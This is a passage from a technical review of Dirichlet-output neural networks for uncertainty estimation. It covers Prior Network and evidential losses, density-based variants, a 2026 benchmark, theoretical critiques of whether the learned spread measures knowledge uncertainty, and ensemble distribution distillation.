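| Ordinary network, highest probability | 68.8 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
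| Outlier exposure, highest probability | 89.5 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| Prior Network with reverse KL, mutual information | 83.8 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Nandy and colleagues' loss, mutual information | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.5 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network comes from the OOD examples. The reverse-KL Prior Network did worse than outlier exposure on all three sets, although the two were about equal with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. A Dirichlet output alone therefore does not guarantee better OOD detection than a softmax classifier trained on the same data. The loss in the last row did, however, add between four and six points.

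### Moving unfamiliar inputs to the corners

Nandy and colleagues designed that loss after finding a weakness in reverse KL. A network trained with reverse KL can give a clear image and an ambiguous one the same precision but different spreads. Their example compares Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) with Dir(34, 34, 34). Both have a precision of 102, but the mutual information is 0.0008 for the confident Dirichlet and 0.0097 for the ambiguous one. The rule that mutual information depends almost entirely on precision does not hold when parameters are this far below one. With a hundred classes and the same precision, the values are 0.02 and 0.23. In practice the networks also gave lower precision to images they misclassified. As a result, the outputs for ambiguous familiar images look more like those for unfamiliar images, for which the target is also a spread-out Dirichlet.

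They solve this by dropping the flat target for OOD examples and pushing those outputs into the corners of the simplex, with all parameters well below one. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.84, compared with 0.03 for Dir(10, 10, 10) and 0.10 for Dir(3, 3, 3). The forward divergence produced this corner-heavy shape by accident for ambiguous familiar images, but here the training assigns it to unfamiliar ones.

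The loss controls the mean and the precision separately:

L_in = −ln p(y | x) − (λ_in / K) Σ sigmoid(z_c)

L_out = H(uniform, p(· | x)) − (λ_out / K) Σ sigmoid(z_c)

In both lines, the first term is a cross-entropy on the softmax, which sets the mean. For OOD examples, it pushes the class probabilities towards equal values. The second term acts through a sigmoid on the logits z_c, and the Dirichlet parameters are exp(z_c). Training raises the logits of familiar inputs because λ_in is positive, and lowers those of OOD examples because λ_out is negative. Nandy and colleagues intend logits of around 5 and −5, which correspond to parameters of about 148 and 0.007. The sigmoid levels off beyond such values, so the cross-entropy mainly drives further training. Using the precision in place of the sigmoid made the loss overflow, because the exponential has no upper limit.

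This loss also requires a different uncertainty measure. Differential entropy is very low for a Dirichlet concentrated in the corners, so it ranks unfamiliar inputs as the most certain. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the OOD data, differential entropy scored 6.0% and mutual information scored 99.0%. This reverses the 2018 result on noisy digits.

The new loss also corrected a side effect of reverse KL, which had made the highest class probability worse at separating errors from correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for this separation was 86.8% for an ordinary network, 79.3% for the reverse-KL Prior Network, and 86.4% with the new loss.

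### The evidential loss

Many applications have no suitable OOD examples, or have too many kinds of unfamiliar input for any collection to represent them. The evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues needs only the labelled data. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, write out its loss, which in the notation used here is

L = Σ (y_c − m_c)² + Σ m_c(1 − m_c)/(α₀ + 1) + λ_t KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

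where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and m_c is the Dirichlet mean. The first sum is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which falls as the precision rises. Together they equal the expected squared error of a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet.

The last term penalises evidence for wrong classes. The parameters α̃ are the network's output with the labelled class reset to one, so the term is zero if all the evidence is for the right class. Suppose the label is the first of three classes. An output of (28, 1, 1) gives α̃ = (1, 1, 1) and a penalty of zero, while (28, 4, 1) gives α̃ = (1, 4, 1) and a penalty of 0.95 before weighting. The weight λ_t starts low and rises over the early epochs, because a full penalty from the start would push a network that cannot yet classify towards flat outputs for every input.

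When two classes overlap, evidence for either is sometimes for the wrong class, so the penalty limits it, but nothing limits the evidence on clear images. Raising the output from (28, 1, 1) to (280, 1, 1) reduces the sum of the first two terms from 0.011 to 0.0001 and leaves the penalty at zero. Tang and colleagues identify this as the central fault of the method. The network can most easily reduce the loss further by enlarging its weights and internal features, which increases the evidence for every input, so that even random noise gets large evidence. The loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs to counteract this.

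The squared error was one of three options that Sensoy and colleagues considered. Tsiligkaridis (2019), in *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, sets out the other two. One is the cross-entropy of the Dirichlet mean, −ln(α_y/α₀), where y is the labelled class. The other is the expected cross-entropy over the Dirichlet, ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y). Sensoy and colleagues rejected both because they produced excessive evidence and trained less stably. Tsiligkaridis proposes a fourth option, a bound on the expected size of the largest error in any class:

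F = (E[(1 − π_y)^p] + Σ_{c≠y} E[π_c^p])^(1/p)

The expectations have closed forms in terms of gamma functions. A larger p brings the bound closer to the largest single error, which is meant to stop the network from strongly favouring one wrong class when it makes a mistake. But Tsiligkaridis proves that F always falls as the parameter of the labelled class grows. His penalty, like that of Sensoy and colleagues, applies only to the wrong classes, so evidence for the right class remains unlimited.

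The cross-entropy of the mean is a plug-in loss, which applies an ordinary classification loss to the Dirichlet mean instead of averaging that loss over the Dirichlet. It is simple and suits the prediction itself, but it has no separate term for the spread. This may be why vacuity worked well only with an added penalty in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*.

### Penalising all of the evidence

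An obvious repair is to apply the penalty to the whole Dirichlet, including the labelled class. Belief matching, a method from 2020, does this with the expected cross-entropy:

L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

In Bayesian terms, the flat Dirichlet is a prior over the class probabilities. With λ = 1, the loss is the standard objective of variational inference, which fits an approximate posterior by balancing agreement with the data against distance from the prior. Any other λ amounts to counting each label 1/λ times, which gives what statisticians call a generalised or tempered posterior.

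Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, analyse this loss and work out what a sufficiently flexible network would learn from unlimited data. With ν = 1/λ, the best output is

α_c = 1 + ν p(c | x)

The probabilities p(c | x) add up to one, so the precision is K + ν for every input. With three classes and λ = 0.01, a clear image has the target (101, 1, 1) and an evenly ambiguous one (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), the same targets that reverse KL produces with β = 100. Both have a vacuity of 3/103, or about 0.03. This value depends on the choice of λ and would stay the same with a million more images.

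So the penalty stops the evidence from growing without limit, but the designer chooses the limit. Carlotti and colleagues conclude that this kind of training learns the class probabilities, while the uncertainty has to be set from outside. A network that memorises its training labels does slightly worse still, since it outputs (101, 1, 1), or the equivalent for another class, even for ambiguous images. A real network can still vary its precision because training is never perfect. On unfamiliar inputs, the formula doesn't constrain the output, which depends on how the network generalises.

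Tang and colleagues make a similar change to the evidential loss. They keep the expected squared error but apply the penalty to all classes, with a weight that they call β. They also replace the last layer so that evidence depends on the angle between the features of an image and a learned prototype for each class:

e_c = softplus(γ(cos(features, prototype_c) − m))

A cosine cannot exceed one, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)), and the network cannot raise the evidence just by enlarging the features. The limit can still move during training because the network also learns γ and m. Tang and colleagues report better OOD detection than with earlier evidential networks.

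Tang and colleagues also try to justify the "one" in α_c = 1 + e_c, which subjective logic does not require. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule that adds a prior weight W, divided among the K classes by a base rate. Adding one to every class is the special case with W = K and equal base rates, so on a thousand-class problem the prior counts as much as a thousand observations. Some later evidential networks treat W as an adjustable setting. Tang and colleagues prove that, among values of one or more, adding one minimises an upper bound on the error for new data. This supports their choice, but the value that minimises the bound need not minimise the error itself.

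### Basing the evidence on density

If evidence is supposed to behave like a count of similar training examples, one can try to estimate that count directly. A Posterior Network does this in two steps. An encoder first compresses the input to a short vector z. Then, for each class, a normalising flow, which is a neural network that represents a probability density, estimates how common vectors like z are among training inputs of that class. As Hofman and colleagues describe it, the parameters are

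α_c = 1 + N_c p(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c. With 5,000 images in a class, a density of 0.02 gives 100 units of evidence, while a density of 0.000001 gives 0.005 and leaves the parameter at about one. An input far from every class should therefore get an almost flat Dirichlet without any OOD examples in training. The encoder and the flows learn together from the expected cross-entropy, plus a small reward for higher differential entropy. That reward equals the penalty in belief matching apart from a constant.

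The density p(z | c) depends on the scale of the vector z. Suppose z has 16 dimensions and the vectors of one ImageNet class, with about 1,280 training images, form a Gaussian cluster. If the standard deviation in each dimension is 1, the evidence at the centre of the cluster is only 0.0005. If it is 0.35, the evidence is about 10,000. The encoder can learn either scale, so, as in the other methods, the evidence is not a real count of examples. The encoder can also map an unfamiliar image to the middle of a familiar cluster, because it learned to keep only what separates the training classes. Even an accurate flow then assigns the image a high density.

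The Natural Posterior Network replaces the separate densities with a single one. It multiplies an overall count by the class probabilities from a classifier:

α_c = 1 + n(z) p(c | z)

where n(z) is proportional to the density of z over all classes. This needs only one flow regardless of the number of classes, but the encoder can fail in the same way.

The density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues use the same product without the jointly trained encoder. With a flat prior, the formula is

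α_c = 1 + n p(x) p(c | x)

where n is the size of the training set, p(x) is the estimated density of the input and p(c | x) comes from a classifier. In a small region around x one expects about n p(x) training examples per unit of volume, and a share p(c | x) of them in class c. This replaces the fixed ν of belief matching with a number that falls in sparse regions and rises as data accumulate. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates converge to the truth. The density model and the classifier can be trained separately, and the classifier can be of any kind, even a random forest.

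They report more robust and better-calibrated uncertainty when the data change. However, the proviso about the density estimate is hard to meet for photographs, which have thousands of pixels, because density is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions. The problem of scale also returns, because density is measured per unit of volume. Expressing each of d input features in units half as large divides the density, and therefore the evidence, by 2^d. The method looks most suitable for data with few features or with a trusted, fixed representation.

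### How these networks compare with other methods in 2026

The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues allows a comparison on equal terms. They ran each method three times, mostly with the settings from the paper that introduced it. The "rejection" columns below give the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, and the other columns give AUROC for OOD detection. All values are percentages. Near OOD inputs resemble the familiar classes, while far OOD inputs are quite different from them.

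| Method | ImageNet rejection | ImageNet near OOD | ImageNet far OOD | CIFAR-10 rejection | CIFAR-10 near OOD | CIFAR-10 far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
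| Natural Posterior Network | none reported | none reported | none reported | 88.8 | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |

The evidential network and the Posterior Network both perform closer to the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where the Posterior Network's OOD detection falls to near chance. The Natural Posterior Network's OOD scores are far below chance, so it usually assigned more evidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This result was consistent across three runs, but they all used the same implementation and settings, so it may reflect a training failure that other settings would avoid.

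Deep deterministic uncertainty, which is not a Dirichlet network, trains a classifier under a constraint that keeps distances between its features meaningful, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It also needs only one forward pass. On CIFAR-10 it detected far OOD inputs slightly better than the ensemble did, but on ImageNet it did well only on far OOD inputs. So density can evidently be a useful signal, and the problems with Posterior Networks probably come from how they learn the representation and the density together.

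In an active learning test on a table of measurements of handwritten letters, with 26 classes, the evidential network averaged 17.7% accuracy over the rounds of labelling, while an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. Poor choice of examples to label cannot explain a gap that large, so the evidential network must have failed to learn the classification.

The result tables don't include the losses from 2026. They also leave out Prior Networks, although the package implements them. The best evidence for Prior Networks is still from 2018 to 2020, on small images and at most 200 classes.

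### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Setting to watch | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, forward KL | Labels and OOD examples | Target precision and the weight of the added cross-entropy | Mutual information is higher for ambiguous familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones; many errors when there are many classes |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | Labels and OOD examples | Choice of OOD examples | AUROC near 50% on an OOD set unlike the one in training |
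| Representation-gap loss of Nandy and colleagues | Labels and OOD examples | λ_in above zero and λ_out below it | Parameters for OOD inputs stay above one |
| Evidential network | Labels | Weight of the penalty and how fast it rises | Evidence keeps growing on clear images, or is large for random noise; accuracy collapses |
| Belief matching | Labels | Penalty weight λ | Precision is close to K + 1/λ for every input, familiar or not |
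| Variational version of Tang and colleagues | Labels and a new last layer | Penalty weight β | The limit on evidence rises throughout training |
| Posterior Network | Labels and a density model for each class | Dimensions of the compressed vector | Unfamiliar inputs land inside familiar clusters |
| Natural Posterior Network | Labels and one density model | Scale of the overall count | AUROC below 50% |
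| Density-informed pseudo-counts | Any classifier and a density model of the inputs | Density model and units of the features | Evidence is near zero, or enormous, for nearly all familiar inputs |

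## What the spread of a directly trained Dirichlet network measures

Knowledge uncertainty should fall as a model sees more data. But in most of the methods above, the designer sets the precision on familiar inputs by choosing either a target or the weight of a penalty. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups of theorists analyzed the resulting spread and concluded that it does not measure knowledge uncertainty on familiar inputs.

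### Why labels cannot teach the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish three levels: observed labels such as "cat", the class probabilities for an input, and a distribution over those probabilities. The labels of many similar inputs are evidence about the class probabilities. To learn the distribution in the same way, a network would need a sample of probability vectors for each input, but each input has only one vector of true class probabilities. The distribution describes what the learner believes, and the labels contain no correct belief to compare it with.

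Their simplest example is a coin, which is equivalent to a classifier that always gets the same input. Suppose it lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and the learner must output a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet for two classes) over the probability of heads. If the loss is the squared error or cross-entropy averaged over that distribution, any spread raises it, because the average loss of different guesses is higher than the loss of their average. The best output therefore puts all its weight on 0.7. The best output is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, even though the larger sample justifies far more certainty.

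The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet, which works like a Bayesian prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference applies one prior to the whole dataset, so the prior has little influence after 10,000 observations. The losses for Dirichlet networks add the penalty to every example, so its weight relative to the data stays the same as the dataset grows. If the penalty is heavy, a broad distribution gives the lowest loss even when the coin is known to be fair. Bengs and colleagues interpret this output as "knowing the prediction does not matter". The designer could lower the penalty as the dataset grows, but would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

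This leaves open whether a better loss is possible. For ordinary predictions, proper scoring rules such as NLL give the best expected score to the true probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a similar rule for distributions over probabilities and concluded that there seems to be none.

Suppose one learner's belief about an input is Dir(1,1) and another's is Dir(100,100). Both give each label a probability of one half, so if the loss is computed from a single label, any output has the same expected loss for both learners. The same outputs are therefore best for both, and no such loss can reward each learner for reporting its own belief.

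The theorem applies only to losses that meet at least one of two conditions, and some losses meet neither, hence the word "seems". According to the theorem, a loss that meets either condition cannot be proper even in the weak sense, which only requires an honest report to tie for best. That looks too strong, because the squared error of the Dirichlet mean meets one of the conditions, and an honest report ties for best under it. But when reports tie, minimizing the loss does not favor the right spread, so the practical conclusion still holds.

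### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

If the data contain no correct spread, judging the network's spread requires another standard. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose one based on retraining in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Their method is to draw a new training set of N examples, train an ordinary classifier on it, record its prediction for the input x, and repeat this many times. The recorded predictions form a reference distribution, whose spread shows how much the prediction depends on which N examples were drawn.

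This measure of knowledge uncertainty depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the only correct one. They claim that a Dirichlet network with a matching architecture and optimiser should come close to it.

Testing this requires an unlimited supply of new datasets, so the experiment used an artificial problem with two classes and one input feature. In training, the feature x lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The reference distribution came from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a separate sample. The experiment compared it with Beta distributions from networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The comparison covered x from 0 to 1, so half of the range had no training data.

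When the network was trained on the expected cross-entropy with no penalty, its 95% interval was narrow. Adding an entropy penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The distance from the reference was relatively large for all weights from 0 to 0.5, both inside and outside the training range.

Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. Without a penalty, the Beta parameters under the expected cross-entropy were still growing after 15,000 epochs, as expected if the best output is a single point. Under a plug-in loss, which depends only on the mean, the parameters varied widely from run to run. Adding a penalty reduced both problems. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as fixing an "uncertainty budget", a total the network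 can distribute over the training examples but not exceed.

They also prove that for any data distribution there is some penalty weight and some input for which the learned spread differs from the reference. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a different weight could make the two agree, which a designer would want to know.

### A target without a sample size

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, answer this by calculating the best output exactly. They first show that, on familiar inputs, the reverse-KL Prior Network, belief matching, the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network all minimise the same quantity, apart from constants, even though their losses have different justifications. The Prior Network's target precision β corresponds to 1/λ in the others, where λ is the weight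 of the penalty.

The calculation is easiest to follow with the belief-matching loss. Let η_c be the true probability of class c for an input x, and let a be the parameters of the prior, usually all ones. The network cannot see the label, so what matters is the loss averaged over the labels that x could have:

L = Σ η_c E[−ln π_c] + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(a))

The expectation is over the network's output Dir(α), whose density is q(π). The KL divergence is the expected value of ln q(π) − ln Dir(π | a). Taking out the factor λ and writing ν for 1/λ gives

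L = λ E[ln q(π) − ln Dir(π | a) − ν Σ η_c ln π_c]

Apart from its normalising constant, the prior density is the product of π_c^(a_c − 1) over the classes. The last term multiplies this density by π_c^(ν η_c) for each class, so the exponents add up:

∏ π_c^(a_c − 1) × ∏ π_c^(ν η_c) = ∏ π_c^(a_c + ν η_c − 1)

The result is another Dirichlet, with parameters a + νη. The loss is therefore

L = λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(a + νη)) + constant

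A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best output is Dir(a + νη(x)). With a flat prior, this matches the formula Carlotti and colleagues obtained. It contains the true class probabilities and a training setting, but not the number of training examples.

Take two classes with η = (0.9, 0.1), and compare ν = 10 with ν = 1,000:

| | ν = 10 | ν = 1,000 |
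|---|---|---|
| Best output | Dir(10, 2) | Dir(901, 101) |
| Mean | (0.833, 0.167) | (0.899, 0.101) |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.451 | 0.327 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.412 | 0.326 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0.038 | 0.0005 |

Dir(10, 2) is the belief a Bayesian with a flat prior would hold after seeing 10 labels for this input, 9 of the first class and 1 of the second. Dir(901, 101) is the belief after 1,000 labels in the same proportions. So ν takes the place of the sample size, but the designer chooses it before training. With ν = 10, a network trained on a thousand images and one trained on a billion have the same target, Dir(10, 2). More data only help the network estimate η.

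The network's estimate of data uncertainty is also wrong. The entropy of the true probabilities is 0.325. The estimate should be almost exactly that with ν = 1,000, but 0.412 with ν = 10, because the prior pulls the mean towards equal probabilities and the limited precision changes the average entropy.

The formula also shows why adjusting the penalty cannot solve the problem raised by Jürgens and colleagues. A value of ν might match the reference distribution for one input and one sample size, but it would no longer match if the amount of data doubled.

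The same is true of the Posterior Network, even though its parameters 1 + N_c p(z | c) include the number of training examples in each class, because the encoder can rescale z to compensate. If N_c doubles, the loss is lowest when the encoder and flows halve the density, which brings the evidence back to the same target. Density-informed pseudo-counts avoid this because they take the evidence from a separate density estimate instead of learning it from the loss.

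This analysis, like that of Carlotti and colleagues, assumes a flexible network and unlimited data, and it does not determine the output for unfamiliar inputs. The target for the squared-error loss of evidential networks has no simple formula, and Shen and colleagues analyse a version of this loss that penalises evidence for every class, including the correct one. The forward-KL Prior Network has a different best output, but its hand-set targets do not include the sample size either.

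### Two corrections to the 2022 paper

Shen and colleagues found an error in Bengs and colleagues' 2022 proofs for losses with a penalty. The differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point is minus infinity, because differential entropy falls without limit as a distribution narrows, but Bengs and colleagues took it to be zero. A penalty that rewards entropy therefore makes the loss infinite for such a distribution, however small the penalty's weight.

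The correction invalidates the 2022 theorem that a sufficiently small penalty still leads to a single point. Another 2022 theorem stated that a sufficiently large penalty stops the distribution from converging to the true probabilities. The formula above shows that any positive λ prevents convergence to a point, which is a stronger result, so the correction strengthens the overall objection.

In the 2022 paper's simulation, uncertainty does fall with more data. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution was 6.53 bits after 100 tosses and 4.87 bits after 1,000, compared with about 10 bits for a flat distribution. But the simulation seems to apply the penalty once to the whole dataset, like a single prior whose influence fades as data accumulates, whereas the networks apply it to each example. With squared error, a penalty applied once makes the best distribution approximately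 a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), and the entropy of that curve on the paper's grid of 1,000 bins matches both reported values. Evidence about the networks therefore has to come from training them.

### Training with more data and different penalties

Shen and colleagues tested the reverse-KL Prior Network, belief matching and the two kinds of posterior network by training each on samples of different sizes and measuring accuracy and average mutual information on separate test images. Accuracy rose with more data, while mutual information stayed almost constant and did not approach zero. The result was similar on an artificial two-dimensional problem. In a second test they varied λ and found that the reported data uncertainty changed with it, even though the overlap between the classes stayed the same.

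The first test is more damaging because it does not depend on the theorem's idealised assumptions. Real networks have limited capacity and finite data, so their knowledge uncertainty could have fallen for reasons the formula leaves out, but it did not fall in these experiments.

The choice of penalty is also not standardized. In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained the evidential network with a final penalty weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, raising the weight gradually over 100 epochs in one case and 5 in the other. A vacuity of 0.1 from one network therefore cannot be compared with the same value from the other, though the settings may be sensible for training each network.

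By 2026 the objection had reached the general literature. Haußmann and colleagues warn in a review that the learned knowledge uncertainty may not vanish with unlimited data, depending on the loss and the penalty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for measuring knowledge uncertainty properly. It also notes that few tools exist for checking estimates of knowledge uncertainty from any method, and proposes a form of calibration for these estimates.

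### Why these networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs

A Dirichlet network can still be a good OOD detector, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a belief matching network trained on CIFAR-10 without OOD examples reached an AUROC of 97.5% on house numbers and 87.4% on TinyImageNet, with mutual information as the score.

Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing Dirichlet networks with energy-based OOD detection, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for ordinary classifiers. The energy of an input is

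E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_c)

where z_c are the logits. Training combines the usual cross-entropy with penalties that push the energy of familiar inputs below one threshold and that of OOD examples above another. If the Dirichlet parameters are exp(z_c), the sum is the precision, so the energy is simply −ln α₀. A Prior Network does nearly the same thing when it learns a precision of about ν on familiar inputs and K on unfamiliar ones. For ten classes and ν = 10,000, the corresponding energies are about −9.2 and −2.3. On this reading, the precision is a learned score for familiarity, and the Dirichlet is a convenient way to train it.

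Two further experiments support this interpretation. In the first, Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and smaller values consistently gave better OOD detection. At λ = 0.1 the target precision for a familiar image is only twice that of a flat Dirichlet (20 versus 10), while at λ = 0.0001 it is 10,010, and the larger gap is easier to detect. But if precision measured what the network knew, a value of 10,010 would mean that it had seen 10,000 labels for each photograph.

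In the second experiment they replaced the loss with the squared difference between ln α and the logarithm of the target parameters. This loss does not use the Dirichlet distribution, but the networks detected OOD inputs about as well as before. Detection seems to depend on training the networks to give large outputs for familiar inputs, whichever loss is used.

The energy-based interpretation is most complete for networks that train on OOD examples. Without such examples, success depends on how the network generalises. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may act as estimates of density in the network's feature space, but say this needs more research.

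Detection is also less reliable than the best figures suggest. Belief matching scored only 71.5% on house numbers when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. The reverse-KL Prior Network scored 72.6% on the same images with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, far below what Malinin and Gales had reported. Shen and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch. Removing these layers improved the Prior Network's OOD detection.

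The Natural Posterior Network scored 17.8% on house numbers with mutual information and 67.0% with differential entropy. These scores resemble its below-chance results in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, which makes it less likely that a fault in one implementation explains them.

Some researchers accept the objection and use the method anyway. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, model clicks on search results as the probability that a user looks at a position times the probability that the item there is attractive. Their network outputs a Beta distribution for each item's attractiveness, and they learn another for each position. They show that their own objective is highest when every Beta distribution shrinks to a single point, so in theory training on it cannot produce the right spread. They defend evidential learning as a useful heuristic,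 following an earlier argument by Meinert and colleagues about regression, and point to entropy penalties as a common fix. In their experiments, the model captured uncertainty on unseen data.

This defence is reasonable if the application only needs a ranking and someone has tested that ranking on realistic data. It doesn't justify interpreting the numbers themselves as amounts of knowledge.

### Using the spread, and where to get a better one

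The precision of a directly trained network is therefore best treated as a score, with a threshold chosen on held-out data and chosen again after any change to the penalty, the target precision or the number of classes. Low mutual information on familiar inputs is not evidence that the training set was large enough, nor is high mutual information evidence that more labels would help. Anyone who needs to answer those questions can repeat the test of Shen and colleagues by training on, say, a tenth of the data and then on all of it. If the average knowledge uncertainty on familiar test inputs hardly changes, it does not measure what the network has learned from the data.

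Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of weights, which means the spread is trained toward an artificial target set by the loss. Using an ensemble as the teacher provides the variation that a single set of weights lacks.

Such a teacher provides a sample of probability vectors for each input, which the labels do not. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.9, and five networks trained on a small dataset give it 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a precision of about 9. If five networks trained on much more data give 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the precision is about 450. The student's target therefore depends on how closely the data determine the prediction, and nobody has to choose ν.

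The 2023 impossibility result does not apply here either, because it concerns losses that compare a distribution with a label, whereas the student's loss compares a distribution with the teacher's predictions. Shen and colleagues trained a student to imitate networks fitted to random subsets of the data. As expected, the student's knowledge uncertainty fell steadily as the dataset grew.

This only works if the teacher's members agree more on familiar inputs as the data increase and continue to disagree on unfamiliar ones, which Shen and colleagues state as an assumption. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread leaves out the variation that would come from collecting a different dataset, which the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues includes. If all the members are confident in the same wrong answer, the student will learn to be confident in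 it too.

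## Distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet network

Distribution distillation, which Malinin and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains one Dirichlet network, the student, on the separate predictions of many networks, the teacher. One first trains the teacher's members, then records each member's prediction for every input in the transfer set, and finally fits the student's Dirichlet to those predictions. The fitting usually fails unless one softens the predictions at the start and gradually returns them to normal.

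### Choosing the teacher

The teacher can be any source of several predictions for the same input, such as networks trained from different random seeds, one network run repeatedly with dropout, networks trained on random subsets of the data, or sets of weights sampled from an approximate posterior. The student can learn only the disagreement present in its teacher's predictions, so the choice of teacher determines what the student's knowledge uncertainty measures. Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds reflects how much a prediction depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training on random subsets makes the disagreement also reflect how much the prediction depends on which examples were in the training set.

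The architecture of the ensemble's members also affects how well its uncertainty detects OOD data. Malinin and colleagues mainly used VGG-16, a simple image network that was already old in 2019, but they also measured ensembles of the more accurate Wide ResNet. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN as the OOD data, the VGG ensemble had an AUROC of 88.4% using knowledge uncertainty and 82.4% using total uncertainty. The Wide ResNet ensemble had 78.8% and 82.7%, so for it total uncertainty worked better. The Wide ResNets made fewer errors (15.6% against 26.3%), but their disagreement was a poorer sign of unfamiliar data, and a student that reproduced it faithfully would have the same weakness.

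### Fitting the Dirichlet to the predictions

Mean distillation minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's average prediction and the student's output. Training the student on each member's prediction separately would not preserve the members' disagreement. Cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so the average of the separate losses equals the loss on the average prediction, and the same output minimises both.

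Distribution distillation treats the members' predictions π^(1), …, π^(M) as samples from a Dirichlet and looks for the parameters that make them most likely. For one input, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ_m ln Dir(π^(m) | α) = Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σ_c (α_c − 1) ℓ_c

where ℓ_c = (1/M) Σ_m ln π_c^(m) is the average log-probability that the members give to class c. Setting the derivative with respect to α_c to zero gives

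ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) = ℓ_c

The left side is the expected value of ln π_c under the student's Dirichlet, so the best fit reproduces the teacher's average log-probability for every class.

These averages reflect disagreement among the members. If all members output (0.5, 0.5), both values of ℓ are −0.69, and the loss keeps falling as the precision grows. If half output (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), the mean is still (0.5, 0.5), but both values of ℓ are −1.20, and the best fit is approximately Dir(0.65, 0.65).

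The loss equals the forward KL divergence up to a constant. This divergence failed with single labels but suits a sample of probability vectors. The loss contains logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and a probability that the computer rounds to zero has no finite logarithm. Malinin and colleagues therefore mix every prediction with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 0.0001.

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, object that no ground-truth Dirichlet exists to train on. The loss does not require one, because samples from the ensemble are enough to fit the parameters. But the lack of a ground truth is still a real limit, since nothing in the procedure checks whether the teacher's spread was right.

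### Starting at a high temperature

A well-trained network gives nearly all the probability to the labelled class on its own training images. For each image, the ensemble members' predictions therefore cluster near one corner of the simplex, where an untrained student's Dirichlet has almost no probability. Malinin and colleagues found the loss very hard to minimise from this starting point.

The solution is to divide the logits by a temperature T. With three classes, logits of (10, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.9999 at T = 1 but only 0.58 at T = 10. Raising the temperature moves the teacher's predictions towards the centre and closer together. The student's parameters become exp(z_c/T), which also makes its Dirichlet more even, so the two distributions overlap from the start. Lowering the temperature to 1 then restores the original spread of the teacher's predictions.

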